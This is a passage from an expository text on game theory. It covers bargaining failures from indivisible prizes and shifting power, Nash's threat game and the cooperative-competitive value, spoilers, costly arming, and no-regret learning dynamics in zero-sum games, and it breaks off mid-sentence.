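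The peaceful result depends on being able to divide the prize into slices as thin as necessary. Fearon showed that if land comes in indivisible pieces, however small, patient sides go to war whenever the side demanding more is dissatisfied and sets the terms. Contests over access often involve indivisible prizes. One side usually controls a bridge or a mountain pass, and can reach places that its rival no longer can. In the interdiction games described earlier, losing one of three separate routes shifted the odds by 1/6. If a concession shifted the odds of a war by the same amount, Powell's condition would rule out a settlement with a dissatisfied rival whenever war destroys less than a seventh of the prize.

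Fearon's (1995) historical example is a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused to give them up in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) objects that rivals can also negotiate over the sources of strength. In his two-round model, the sides divide a territory and, separately, the military resources that determine who would win a war. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is peaceful, however large the shift in power would otherwise be. For instance, East could take the land beyond the ridge and agree to keep its troops off the ridge, which would leave each side's chance of winning a war at 0.5. Chadefaux also argues that Fearon's peaceful slicing depends on both sides being equally patient.

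His solution requires strength that the sides can separate from the prize and hand over in small amounts. The transfer must also be hard to reverse. The peace settlement of 1919 barred German troops from the Rhineland, but they returned in 1936. A promise to leave a ridge empty offers little protection if troops can return overnight. Dismantling a fortress that takes years to rebuild gives the other side time to respond.

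Rivals may fight even when the balance of strength between them never shifts, if maintaining it takes too many resources. Suppose two rivals together use a quarter of their resources every year to deter each other, while a war would destroy a fifth and leave the winner with no one to deter. Peace leaves 75% of the resources to enjoy each year and war would leave 80%, so, as Powell shows, at least one rival must prefer to attack. Both would gain from disarming together, but each would then have to trust the other not to rearm.

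## How does the power to harm the other side change the division?

In the bargain over the two sites, both sides took as given that a fight would leave the attacker with 0.25 and the defender with 2.75 after costs. Often, though, a side can influence the talks by choosing what it will do if they fail. A union, for example, may threaten to strike in the week when a stoppage would cost the employer most. Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to such choices in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*.

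### The threat game

In Nash's model, each side first commits to a threat without seeing the other's choice. A threat is a pure or mixed strategy that the side will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point. The sides then bargain and reach the deal that Nash's 1950 solution selects for that point.

Suppose that payoffs are in money, which the sides can pass to each other. Let s be the largest total they can earn together, and let π₁ and π₂ be what they would get if both carried out their threats. A deal then saves s − π₁ − π₂, and Nash's solution divides this saving equally. Side 1 ends up with

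π₁ + (s − π₁ − π₂)/2 = s/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/2,

and side 2 with s/2 − (π₁ − π₂)/2.

Threats therefore affect the division only through the difference π₁ − π₂. Side 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and side 2 wants it as small as possible. That makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, known as the threat game, even if the original game is not zero-sum. By von Neumann's theorem the threat game has a value, d, so side 1 gets (s + d)/2 and side 2 gets (s − d)/2. Each side can guarantee its amount by choosing its optimal threat, and since the two amounts add up to s, neither can guarantee more.

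A threat improves a side's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If carrying it out would lower the threatening side's payoff by 1 and the other side's by 5, the difference between their payoffs would shift by 4 in the threatening side's favor, and the threat raises that side's share of the bargain by 2.

Much the same holds when the sides cannot transfer payoffs one for one. No other deal would make both sides better off than the final one, so if changing a threat gets one side a better deal, the other side must get a worse one. Nash proved that the threat game still has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs, as Abreu and Pearce (2007) recount in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*.

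### The price of a fight that never happens

In the two-site game, the sites are worth 4 together, so s = 4. Suppose a fight costs the attacker c₁ and the defender c₂. If the attacker would take x in the fight, it would end up with x − c₁ and the defender with 4 − x − c₂. The difference is

2x − 4 + c₂ − c₁.

This is the original payoff x, doubled and then shifted by a constant, and neither change affects which mixtures are best. Both sides therefore threaten the same mixtures that they would use in a real fight. The average of x is then 0.75, so d = −2.5 + c₂ − c₁. The attacker's share is

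(4 + d)/2 = 0.75 + (c₂ − c₁)/2.

With equal costs, this is the payment of 0.75 found earlier, which equals the value of the fight that the two sides avoid. A predictable threat would be worth less. If the attacker threatened to go to A every time, the defender could threaten to close A every time, and with equal costs the payment would drop to zero.

The same calculation converts the expected result of any contest over a fixed prize into a settlement. In the Blotto game with five fields and forces of 1 and 2, the weaker side expected to win 1.25 fields. If fighting would do both sides equal harm, the weaker side can get a settlement worth 1.25 fields without fighting.

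### A cooperative part and a competitive part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reached the same formula by splitting the game in two. If an outcome gives side 1 a payoff of a and side 2 a payoff of b, then

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 and b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2.

Doing this for every outcome produces a team game, in which both sides always get the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. The solution gives each side the best payoff in the team game plus its value in the zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

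In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they will buy 100. Sellers at the same place share its customers equally. Seller 1 makes $1 per hot dog and seller 2 makes $2. Their profits are:

| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at the airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| Seller 1 at the beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

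In the team game, the sellers do best when seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 goes to the beach, for an average of $120 each. In the zero-sum game, both do best at the beach, where seller 1 is $25 below the average and seller 2 is $25 above it. The solution therefore gives seller 1 $95 and seller 2 $145. Seller 1 earns $40 at the airport, and seller 2 pays it another $55 for staying away from the beach.

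Information can also strengthen a player's position. Kalai and Kalai changed the example so that sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, demand is 200 customers on sunny days and zero on cloudy ones, and only seller 1 knows the forecast. Sharing the forecast raises the sellers' expected joint profit from $240 to $260. The whole gain goes to seller 1, whose share rises to $115, while seller 2's stays at $145.

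The split also makes the solution easy to compute. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that this takes polynomial time, because a computer only has to find the largest entry of one table and solve one zero-sum game. The result does not depend on the disputed last axiom of Nash's 1950 solution. When money can change hands freely, either side could gain at most the whole saving from a deal, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also divides the saving equally.

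Losing an action cannot raise a player's coco value, because it cannot increase either the best joint payoff or the player's value in the zero-sum game. The army that burned the bridge behind it gained by losing an option only because it had no other way to commit to fighting. In Nash's model, every player can already commit to any of its strategies, so destroying the alternatives brings no further advantage.

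The method also works for Markov games. Neyman and Kohlberg define s as the most the players could earn together if a single planner chose all their actions, and d as the value of the zero-sum Markov game whose payoff at each step is the difference between the players' payoffs. Both numbers always exist, with or without discounting, so every two-player Markov game has exactly one such solution.

In the two-round contest, for instance, suppose the sides bargain before the first round and have equal fighting costs. The defender then has to pay 2 if its gate stays shut once closed, and 1.5 if the gate can move. The inflexible gate makes the defender worse off by 0.5, just as it would have in a fight.

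### Paying a spoiler

The inspector in the interdiction game can charge for doing nothing. Suppose that getting through the network is worth 1 to the evader, and that the inspector gains nothing by catching it. The largest joint payoff is then 1. If the network's minimum cut has k links, the evader gets through an inspected network with probability 1 − 1/k, which is also the value of the threat game. The inspector's share is therefore

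(1 − (1 − 1/k))/2 = 1/(2k).

With three separate routes, the evader pays a toll of 1/6. If one route closes for good, the toll rises to 1/4. An inspector that controls the only route gets half of what the passage is worth.

In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) call such players "spoilers". Their examples include a small shareholder who sues a company's directors and a municipal employee who makes construction permits expensive to obtain. Many of these cases involve more than two players, so the threat game must be extended to cover them.

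Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, the published version, build on work by John Harsanyi and Lloyd Shapley. They imagine every possible coalition S acting as one player against everyone else. The coalition's threat power, δ(S), is the largest amount by which its members can guarantee that their total payoff exceeds the total payoff of the rest. For the coalition of all players, δ is simply the largest joint payoff. To find what player i gets, average δ(S) over all coalitions of size k that include player i, do this for every size k from 1 to n, and average the n results. With two players this gives (d + s)/2, as before. With three, player 1 gets

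s/3 + (d₁ − (d₂ + d₃)/2)/3,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the players' threat powers when each stands alone.

Kohlberg and Neyman proved that only this rule satisfies five axioms. Four of them are close relatives of Shapley's conditions for dividing the gains of a coalition:

- The players' shares add up to the largest joint payoff.
- Players in identical positions get the same.
- A player that never affects anyone's payoff, and whose own payoff is always zero, gets nothing.
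- If the players play two unrelated games, each gets the sum of its shares in the two.

The new axiom concerns balanced threats. If no coalition has any threat power over the rest, everyone gets the same.

For example, suppose two firms each have a project worth 1, and an official who earns nothing from the projects must approve both or reject both. If the official sides with one firm, approval gives 1 to the pair and 1 to the other firm, while rejection gives everyone nothing, so the pair has no advantage either way. The official alone has no advantage either, because the official can reject the projects but gains nothing by approving them. The threats are therefore balanced, and each of the three gets 2/3.

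With many firms, the official's share of total output approaches a quarter. A coalition of the official and a fraction x of the firms can always reject the projects, which leaves both camps with nothing. It prefers to approve them only if it includes more than half of the firms, in which case it gets 2x − 1 of the total more than the remaining firms do. The average of this advantage over all x from 0 to 1, counting it as zero when x is below 1/2, is 1/4.

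The official's share depends heavily on how approval works. With many firms whose projects are worth the same, Kohlberg and Neyman's results are as follows:

| Who decides | The officials' combined share |
|---|---|
| One official, who decides on each project separately | 50% of total output |
| One official, who decides on all projects together | 25% of total output |
| Two officials, who must both approve all the projects | 42% of total output |
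| Two officials, either of whom can approve all the projects | 8% of total output |
| One official, who can approve only one project | Nearly 100% of that project |

When two officials must both approve, either one can block the firms. But if one approval is enough, the firms can turn to whichever official asks for less, so together the two officials get only a third of what a single official would.

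The threat of punishment can weaken a spoiler. Suppose one official decides on all projects together, and rejecting them carries an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output. The official's share then falls from 1/4 to (1 − c)²/4. A penalty of half the lost output reduces the share to about 6%, even though the official never rejects anything and so never incurs the penalty.

### Threats that hurt the one who makes them

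Older theories of cooperation ignored the harm a player suffers from carrying out its own threats. They measured a player's strength by what it could guarantee itself no matter what the others did. Shapley himself recognized that this measure fails to distinguish a threat that damages only its target from one that damages both sides.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the difference with two firms that sell the same product and plan to collude. Suppose the price is 1 minus their total output, firm 1 produces at no cost and firm 2 has a cost of 0.2 per unit. Together they can earn at most 0.25, when firm 1 produces 0.5 and firm 2 produces nothing. Either firm could flood the market, so neither can guarantee itself a profit, and the older measure gives each 0.125. But flooding the market would cost firm 2 more. In the threat game, each firm's best threat is to produce as much as it would as a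 monopolist, which is 0.5 for firm 1 and 0.4 for firm 2. The price would then fall to 0.1. Firm 1 would earn 0.05 and firm 2 would lose 0.04, so d = 0.09. Firm 1 therefore gets 0.17 from the bargain and firm 2 gets 0.08.

The threat game therefore accounts for the harm a threat would do to both sides. The main objection to it is that it leaves out whether a side would actually carry out its threat. Firm 2 would do better to produce nothing than to produce 0.4 at a loss. If neither firm could commit to a threat, failed talks would lead to the Nash equilibrium of their market, in which firm 1 earns 0.16 and firm 2 earns 0.04. Splitting the remaining 0.05 equally would give them 0.185 and 0.065. Firm 2's ability to commit to a strategy that loses money thus raises its share by nearly a quarter.

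In the two-site game, commitment matters only if the cost of fighting is high enough to deter the attacker. If that cost is below 0.75, the attacker gains from a fight, and the two sides' threats are already best replies to each other, so both would carry them out without commitment. If a fight costs the attacker 1 and the defender nothing, the attacker would lose 0.25 on average by attacking. The formula still gives the attacker a payment of 0.25, because the defender would lose 0.75 from an attack, but a defender that doubted the threat would pay nothing.

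Nash avoided the problem by assuming that threats are binding. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi describes cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. But courts that enforce contracts don't usually enforce threats, so assuming irrevocable threats is much harder to defend than assuming enforceable agreements.

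Bolt and Houba (1998), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, examined whether Nash's division still holds when the parties cannot commit to their threats. They modelled the talks as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, and analysed versions with and without commitment. Their results differed from the standard ones in both versions. They could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which suggests that the usual analysis relies on those assumptions without stating them.

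Abreu and Pearce (2007) found a more favourable result for long relationships. In their model, two equally patient players play the same game repeatedly while they negotiate. Once one accepts the other's offer, a binding contract governs the rest of their play. If both players are known to be fully rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce therefore added a small chance that each player is stubborn and follows a fixed plan of demands and actions.

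A rational player can now pretend to be stubborn. It asks for its share in Nash's threat game, refuses anything less, and carries out Nash's threat in every round until the other side gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks to zero, this strategy guarantees the player almost exactly the share it asks for. The player carries out a painful threat to protect its reputation, since stopping would reveal that it was only pretending.

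The result holds only if the players can make enforceable contracts and the possible stubborn types include one that behaves as Nash recommends. Without contracts, many divisions again become possible, because a player that concedes has no guarantee of what it will get afterwards. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) instead developed Nash's suggestion about how to choose among equilibria. They too found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off model, and they extended the analysis to Markov games.

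### Arming before the talks

So far the means of harm have been free. If they cost something, the power to harm can leave both sides worse off even when neither uses it. Suppose each side in the two-site game can buy a weapon for 0.4 that would raise the other side's cost of fighting by 1. The weapon shifts the payment by 0.5 in its owner's favour, so each side gains by buying one whether or not the other does. If both buy, the two shifts cancel and the payment is still 0.75, but together the sides have spent 0.8, a fifth of what the sites are worth.

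Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked whether the rule for dividing the prize affects this waste. In their model, two agents claim the same piece of land. Each splits a fixed amount of effort between guns and productive labour, and they cannot contract to limit guns. Labour and land produce a consumption good. After arming, the agents can either fight or divide the land by a rule they both expect to follow. If they fight, the winner takes all the contested land, and an agent's chance of winning rises with its own guns and falls with the other's.

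A fight destroys nothing in this model, but both agents still prefer a division. Extra land adds less and less to output, so a guaranteed half of the land is worth more than an even chance of getting all of it. Guns improve an agent's fallback, as in the threat game, but making them takes effort that could have produced goods, which leaves less for the agents to share.

Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules. Two of them depend on an agent's *ideal payoff*, the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight:

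- *Split the surplus* gives both agents the same gain over what they would expect from a fight.
- *Equal sacrifice* makes both agents fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- *Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule* makes each agent's gain over fighting proportional to the most it could have gained.

If the agents start identical, they arm most under the split-the-surplus rule, less under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and least under the equal-sacrifice rule. Each gets half of the land under all three rules, so the extra guns are wasted. Payoffs are therefore highest under equal sacrifice and lowest under split-the-surplus.

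The gaps can be large. Suppose the contested land is the only land, output is the square root of land times labour, each agent has one unit of effort, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. The equilibria are then:

| Rule | Effort that each agent spends on guns | Output that each agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 45% | 0.52 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.57 |
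| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 0.60 |

Without any guns, each agent would get 0.71.

Under the split-the-surplus rule, an extra gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both agents share the loss from a smaller surplus. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, an agent that arms lowers its own ideal payoff because it has less labour to work the land. It benefits only indirectly, by also lowering the other agent's ideal payoff. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule combines the two effects. Anbarci and colleagues did not rank Nash's solution, which is harder to analyse, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

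They suggest that this gives a practical purpose to norms against threats, which can look hypocritical when everyone who endorses them is also armed. If negotiators expect threats to have little effect on the final settlement, they have less reason to invest in them. The same reasoning applies to legal costs before an out-of-court settlement, or to lobbying before a political deal.

But a rule cannot ignore threats altogether. If both agents in the example expected to get half of the land regardless of their guns, neither would arm. Either could then buy one cheap gun, refuse the division and win all the land in a fight, which would give it nearly 1 instead of 0.71. A workable rule has to leave each agent at least as well off as it would be after a fight, and all three of these rules do.

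The ranking also depends on the agents being fairly similar. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that there may be no rule that both agents prefer, but only if one has much more land or effort than the other. Neither "split the surplus" nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule was best for both agents in any of the tests.

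## Does repeated learning lead the players to the equilibrium?

So far, the players have known the payoffs and could work out an equilibrium before acting. Now suppose that an attacker and a defender start without knowing the game, meet at the two sites repeatedly, and adjust their strategies after each round. To make learning as easy as possible, assume that after every round each player sees the average payoff each of its actions would have earned against the mixed strategy the other side just used.

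### Regret and multiplicative weights

A learner's regret after T rounds is the shortfall of its total payoff against the best fixed action in hindsight:

regret = max over a of (Σ uₜ(a)) − Σ uₜ(pₜ),

where pₜ is the mixture it used in round t, uₜ(a) is what action a would have paid in that round, and both sums run over the T rounds. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero whatever the opponent does. No algorithm can promise as much against the best *sequence* of actions, because an adversary can keep changing which action is best.

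The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of every action a by exp(η uₜ(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The step size η determines how strongly the learner reacts to payoffs. With η = ln 2, about 0.69, each extra unit of payoff doubles an action's probability before rescaling.

Let both players in the two-site game start with a coin toss. Going to A would then pay the attacker 1.5 on average and going to B 0.5, so its odds of choosing A over B double from 1:1 to 2:1. The defender would lose 0.5 by closing A and 1.5 by closing B, so its odds of closing A also double. In the second round, A pays 1 and B pays 2/3, and the attacker's odds rise by a further factor of 2^(1/3). Continuing in this way gives:

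| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of going to A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Defender's chance of closing A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

At equilibrium these chances would be 0.25 and 0.75. In round 15 the defender is close to its equilibrium value, but the attacker has nearly stopped going to A, so the defender keeps moving towards closing B. But the players' *averages* over the 20 rounds are 0.21 and 0.74, close to equilibrium.

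### Why the averages converge

The averages come close because of a general theorem. Write p̄ and q̄ for the two players' average strategies over T rounds and ū for the attacker's average payoff. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's mixture, so a fixed action a would have earned the attacker u(a, q̄) per round. The attacker's average regret is therefore

max over p of u(p, q̄) − ū.

The defender loses what the attacker gains, so by the same reasoning its average regret is

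ū − min over q of u(p̄, q).

When we add the two average regrets, ū cancels and the sum equals the exploitability gap of the average strategies (p̄, q̄). This gap goes to zero if both players use no-regret algorithms. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published this result for two-player games in 1999, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to networks of players whose payoffs always add up to zero.

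In the example, the attacker earned 0.705 per round and would have earned 0.773 by always going to A. The defender could have held the attacker to 0.619 by always closing B. The attacker's average regret is 0.069 and the defender's is 0.085, and the gap of the average strategies is their sum, 0.154.

How fast the gap closes depends on the step size η. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) gives a bound of 2η + C/(ηT) on the average regret of multiplicative weights when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, where C depends on the starting mixture. Increasing η raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best η shrinks like 1/√T, and so does the resulting bound. Beaglehole and colleagues bound the total regret with N actions by a constant times √(T log N). This bound grows slowly with N, so going from two actions to the four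 trillion ways of dividing 100 soldiers among ten fields raises it only about 6.5 times, if the range of payoffs stays the same.

*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) showed that some learning rules can also succeed with a fixed step in zero-sum games with two actions per player. Total regret can stay of order √T, so the players' average strategies still approach equilibrium.

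### Why the players keep circling

The theorem constrains only the averages. To see what the strategies themselves do, imagine that the players adjust continuously, in infinitely small steps. For the two-site game, define

D = ¼ ln(1/p) + ¾ ln(1/(1 − p)) + ¾ ln(1/q) + ¼ ln(1/(1 − q)),

where p is the attacker's chance of going to A and q is the defender's chance of closing A. The coefficients are the equilibrium probabilities. D is smallest at the equilibrium and grows without limit as any of the four probabilities approaches zero, so it works as a measure of distance from equilibrium.

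The attacker's half of D (the first two terms) changes at a rate equal to what its current mixture earns minus what its equilibrium mixture would earn. The equilibrium mixture earns 3/4 whatever the defender does, so this rate is the attacker's current payoff minus 3/4. The defender's half changes at a rate of 3/4 minus the same payoff. The two rates cancel, so D never changes. When one player does better than the value of the game, it moves away from its equilibrium mixture while the other moves towards its own at the same speed. Play that starts away from equilibrium therefore circles it forever.

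*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of continuous-time learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. It proves that in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even when the two players use different algorithms from the family. Each player's average regret still falls like 1/t, faster than any discrete-time algorithm can guarantee against an adversary, so low regret is not evidence that play is converging.

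The players gradually abandon any actions that no equilibrium uses, then cycle among the rest. They settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomizes in it. The two-round contest with a gate that stays shut has such an equilibrium, so learners who treat its table of totals as a single game would reach it.

Real learners move in finite steps, which makes the circling worse. A step from a point on a closed curve follows the curve's tangent, so it lands slightly outside the curve. Cheung proved that D rises every round by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of each player's actions differ, and is zero only at equilibrium. Play therefore drifts towards the edge of the strategy space, where some action has probability zero. In the example, the defender's chance of closing B falls to about 1 in 190 on the first swing, in round 7. On the next swing,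 around round 33, it falls below 1 in two million. A smaller step slows the drift but does not stop it. Bailey and Piliouras independently found the same movement away from equilibrium for related algorithms, and for players whose steps differ or shrink over time (*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, 2018).

### A defender cannot play its average after the fact

The circling is harmless if learning is only a way to compute an equilibrium. A defender can simulate both sides, average its strategies over the simulated rounds, and use that average against the real attacker. But a defender that learns while facing the real attacker has to protect the sites with its current mixed strategy rather than the average.

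In round 20 of the example, the defender closes A only 9% of the time. An attacker that knew this could average 2.72 by going to A, compared with at most 0.77 against the defender's average mixture. The exploitability gap of the round-20 strategies is 2.12, about 14 times that of the average strategies. Even the learning attacker, which doesn't search for such weaknesses, soon shifts back to A. The defender loses about 1.7 in round 21 and 2.2 in round 22, compared with the game's value of 0.75.

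A no-regret defender can accept this if only its total losses matter, because over a long enough period it loses on average little more than 0.75 per round against any attacker. But the theorem does not rule out a few bad rounds in a row, which some defenders could not survive. Averaging strategies can also be difficult. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is simple for a table of probabilities, but that there is no clear way to do it for strategies represented by neural networks.

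### Learning that looks one step ahead

The remedy is to make the players respond to where the other side is going. In the two-site game, the attacker's expected payoff can be written as

3/4 + 4xy,

where x is how far its chance of going to A exceeds 1/4, and y is how far the defender's chance of closing A falls short of 3/4. Suppose each player moves its probability in proportion to the advantage of one action over the other, a method called gradient descent-ascent. With step size s, and as long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, one round takes (x, y) to (x + sy, y − sx). This multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + s², so play spirals outwards.

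The extragradient method treats that move as a trial. Both players look at the payoffs at the trial point, go back to where they started, and take the real step using those payoffs. The new position is

(x + s(y − sx), y − s(x + sy)),

and the squared distance is now multiplied by 1 − s² + s⁴, which is below 1 whenever s is. With s = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a round under the plain method and shrinks by about 1% under extragradient.

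Extragradient evaluates the payoffs twice per step. Optimistic methods evaluate them only once, using the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the learner gives each action a weight of exp(η × (its total past payoff + its latest payoff)), so the latest round counts twice. If an action starts to do worse, the learner shifts away from it sooner.

With these methods the strategies actually played approach equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved it for optimistic multiplicative weights, in games with a single equilibrium and for small steps. Cai (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, settled the rate for the two gradient methods, which is 1/√T and cannot be improved for them. The exploitability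 gap shrinks at these rates:

| Method | Average strategies | Strategies actually played |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1/√T | Need not converge |
| Extragradient | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/T | Converge, but with no general rate |

If the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, halving it takes four times as many rounds, while at 1/T it takes twice as many. In any particular game, the optimistic gradient method eventually shrinks the gap exponentially, but the rate depends on a constant that can make progress extremely slow.

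### Learners that cannot forget

The missing rate in the last row is not a gap in the mathematics. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow, even with two actions per player. Their example can be told as another contest over two sites. The defender either spreads its guards or puts them all on A, and the attacker's payoffs are:

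| | Defender spreads its guards | Defender puts all guards on A |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes to A | 0.5 + δ | 0 |
| Attacker goes to B | 0.5 | 1 |

When δ = 0.01, the defender spreads its guards 99% of the time at equilibrium, and the attacker divides its visits almost equally. If both start with a coin toss, the attacker first moves towards B, and the defender learns to spread its guards. Once it does so more than 99% of the time, A becomes the better target, but by at most 0.01 a round, so the attacker needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ to drift back. Meanwhile, the defender keeps collecting evidence in favour of spreading its guards.

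When the attacker passes its equilibrium mixture on the way to A, the defender should start guarding A more often. But the defender chooses its mixture from the sum of all past payoffs, so it needs another long stretch of rounds to offset the earlier ones. Meanwhile, the attacker overshoots. For every small δ, the exploitability gap is still above a fixed constant after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. Therefore, no bound on the gap that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

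The result covers optimistic mirror descent, a general family of methods, with any of several standard measures of the distance between mixtures. Multiplicative weights corresponds to the one based on entropy. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent belongs to the same family but uses ordinary straight-line distance, and it avoids the problem. It starts each update from its current position, so once a probability has reached 1, it keeps no record of further evidence in the same direction. A version that uses the same distance but recomputes its mixture from the whole history is also slow.

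Accelerated versions of the gradient methods are faster, reaching a rate of 1/T in the last iterate. This is the best possible rate for methods of this type, but their bounds grow polynomially with the number of actions. Cai and colleagues achieved the same rate in 2025 with only a logarithmic dependence on that number. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights in private but plays the running average of the algorithm's recommendations, so the average that converges is also the strategy in use. The algorithm needs the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's latest private recommendation. Because payoffs are linear, the player can calculate this as t times the payoffs seen in round t, minus t − 1 times those seen in round t − 1.

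This gives the on-the-job defender the mixture it needs, which is nearly unexploitable now and improves at a known rate. But the attacker has to use the same method, and both players have to see exact average payoffs. Convergence is slower when a player sees only the payoff of the action it took.

### Games that are not zero-sum

The proof for averages worked because one player's payoff cancelled the other's. In other games this fails, and learning without regret leads only to a weaker kind of stability. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over *combinations* of actions such that no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others still follow the draw. In symbols, for every player i and action b,

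E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)],

where a is the combination drawn and a₋ᵢ is the other players' part of it. A player's average regret is exactly what it could have gained by such a commitment over the rounds played so far. If everyone's average regret goes to zero, the record of play therefore approaches the set of these equilibria.

Suppose two friends want to attend a concert together, and each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they go alone. If one coin toss decides where both go, each expects 1.5. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a friend who committed to one concert beforehand would expect at most 1. But each friend's average strategy, taken separately, is to choose either concert with equal probability, and it is not a Nash equilibrium for both to do this independently. Each would expect 0.75 and could get 1 by always going to their favourite. In a zero-sum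 game, the separate average strategies would form a Nash equilibrium.

Coarse correlated equilibria can also include absurd behaviour, in which both friends always choose an action that is worse than another in every circumstance. Suppose that arriving late lowers a friend's payoff by 0.1 wherever the other one is. If one coin toss picks the concert and both always arrive late, each expects 1.4, more than the 1 from committing to go to a favourite on time, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Multiplicative weights would eliminate late arrival, because arriving on time at the same concert always earns more, but the no-regret property alone does not.

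Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no adjustment process in a broad class, in which each player knows only its own payoff function, can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues mentioned in the opening section drops that restriction and applies to every continuous rule without randomness or memory that leaves the players at a Nash equilibrium once they are there. In that theorem, convergence means that some quantity keeps falling until play reaches equilibrium, and has the same value throughout each connected set of equilibria.

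Their counterexample is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If all play flowed downhill into the loop, the space of strategy pairs would need to have a hole through it, as the loop does, but the space has none. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extended the argument to approximate equilibria, where players may still gain a little by switching strategies. The argument works for gains of up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided that the process has to stop at every approximate equilibrium.

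The theorem does not rule out random search, in which players keep jumping to random strategies until they land near an equilibrium. This eventually succeeds, but it can take exponentially long. The exact version of the theorem also depends on coincidences in the payoffs that almost no game has. For games without them, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes rules that always converge. The simplest is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, which requires finding the equilibrium first.

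Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every such rule has a similar defect. They suspect that if players could compute each step quickly, even in a process with exponentially many steps, there would be a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, which computer scientists think is unlikely to exist. They proved that fast steps would have comparably unlikely consequences in two families of rules, and in any rule whose progress towards equilibrium is easy to measure.

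## How much harder is it when the payoffs are unknown?

The learners described so far saw, after every round, what each of their actions would have earned on average. Few real contests are so informative. An attacker that travels to A learns what the trip brought in, but not what a trip to B would have brought. Under such *bandit feedback*, a learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, and that payoff is usually noisy. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which show a gambler only the result of the lever just pulled.)

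A learner can still estimate what each of its actions would earn. If the attacker goes to A with probability p and gets x there, it credits A with x/p and B with nothing. This estimate is right on average, because A gets the credit only with probability p, but it varies widely when p is small. For example, an attacker that goes to A with probability 1/100 and gets 3 there credits A with 300. No-regret algorithms can work with such estimates, and their regret still grows only like √T. By the theorem linking regret to the exploitability gap, the players' average strategies still approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

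What a learner can achieve depends on its aim. Earning the value of the game against any opponent is less demanding than getting both players' actual strategies to reach equilibrium.

### Earning the value against any opponent

*Nash regret* measures how far a learner falls short of the first aim. In a game with value v, it is

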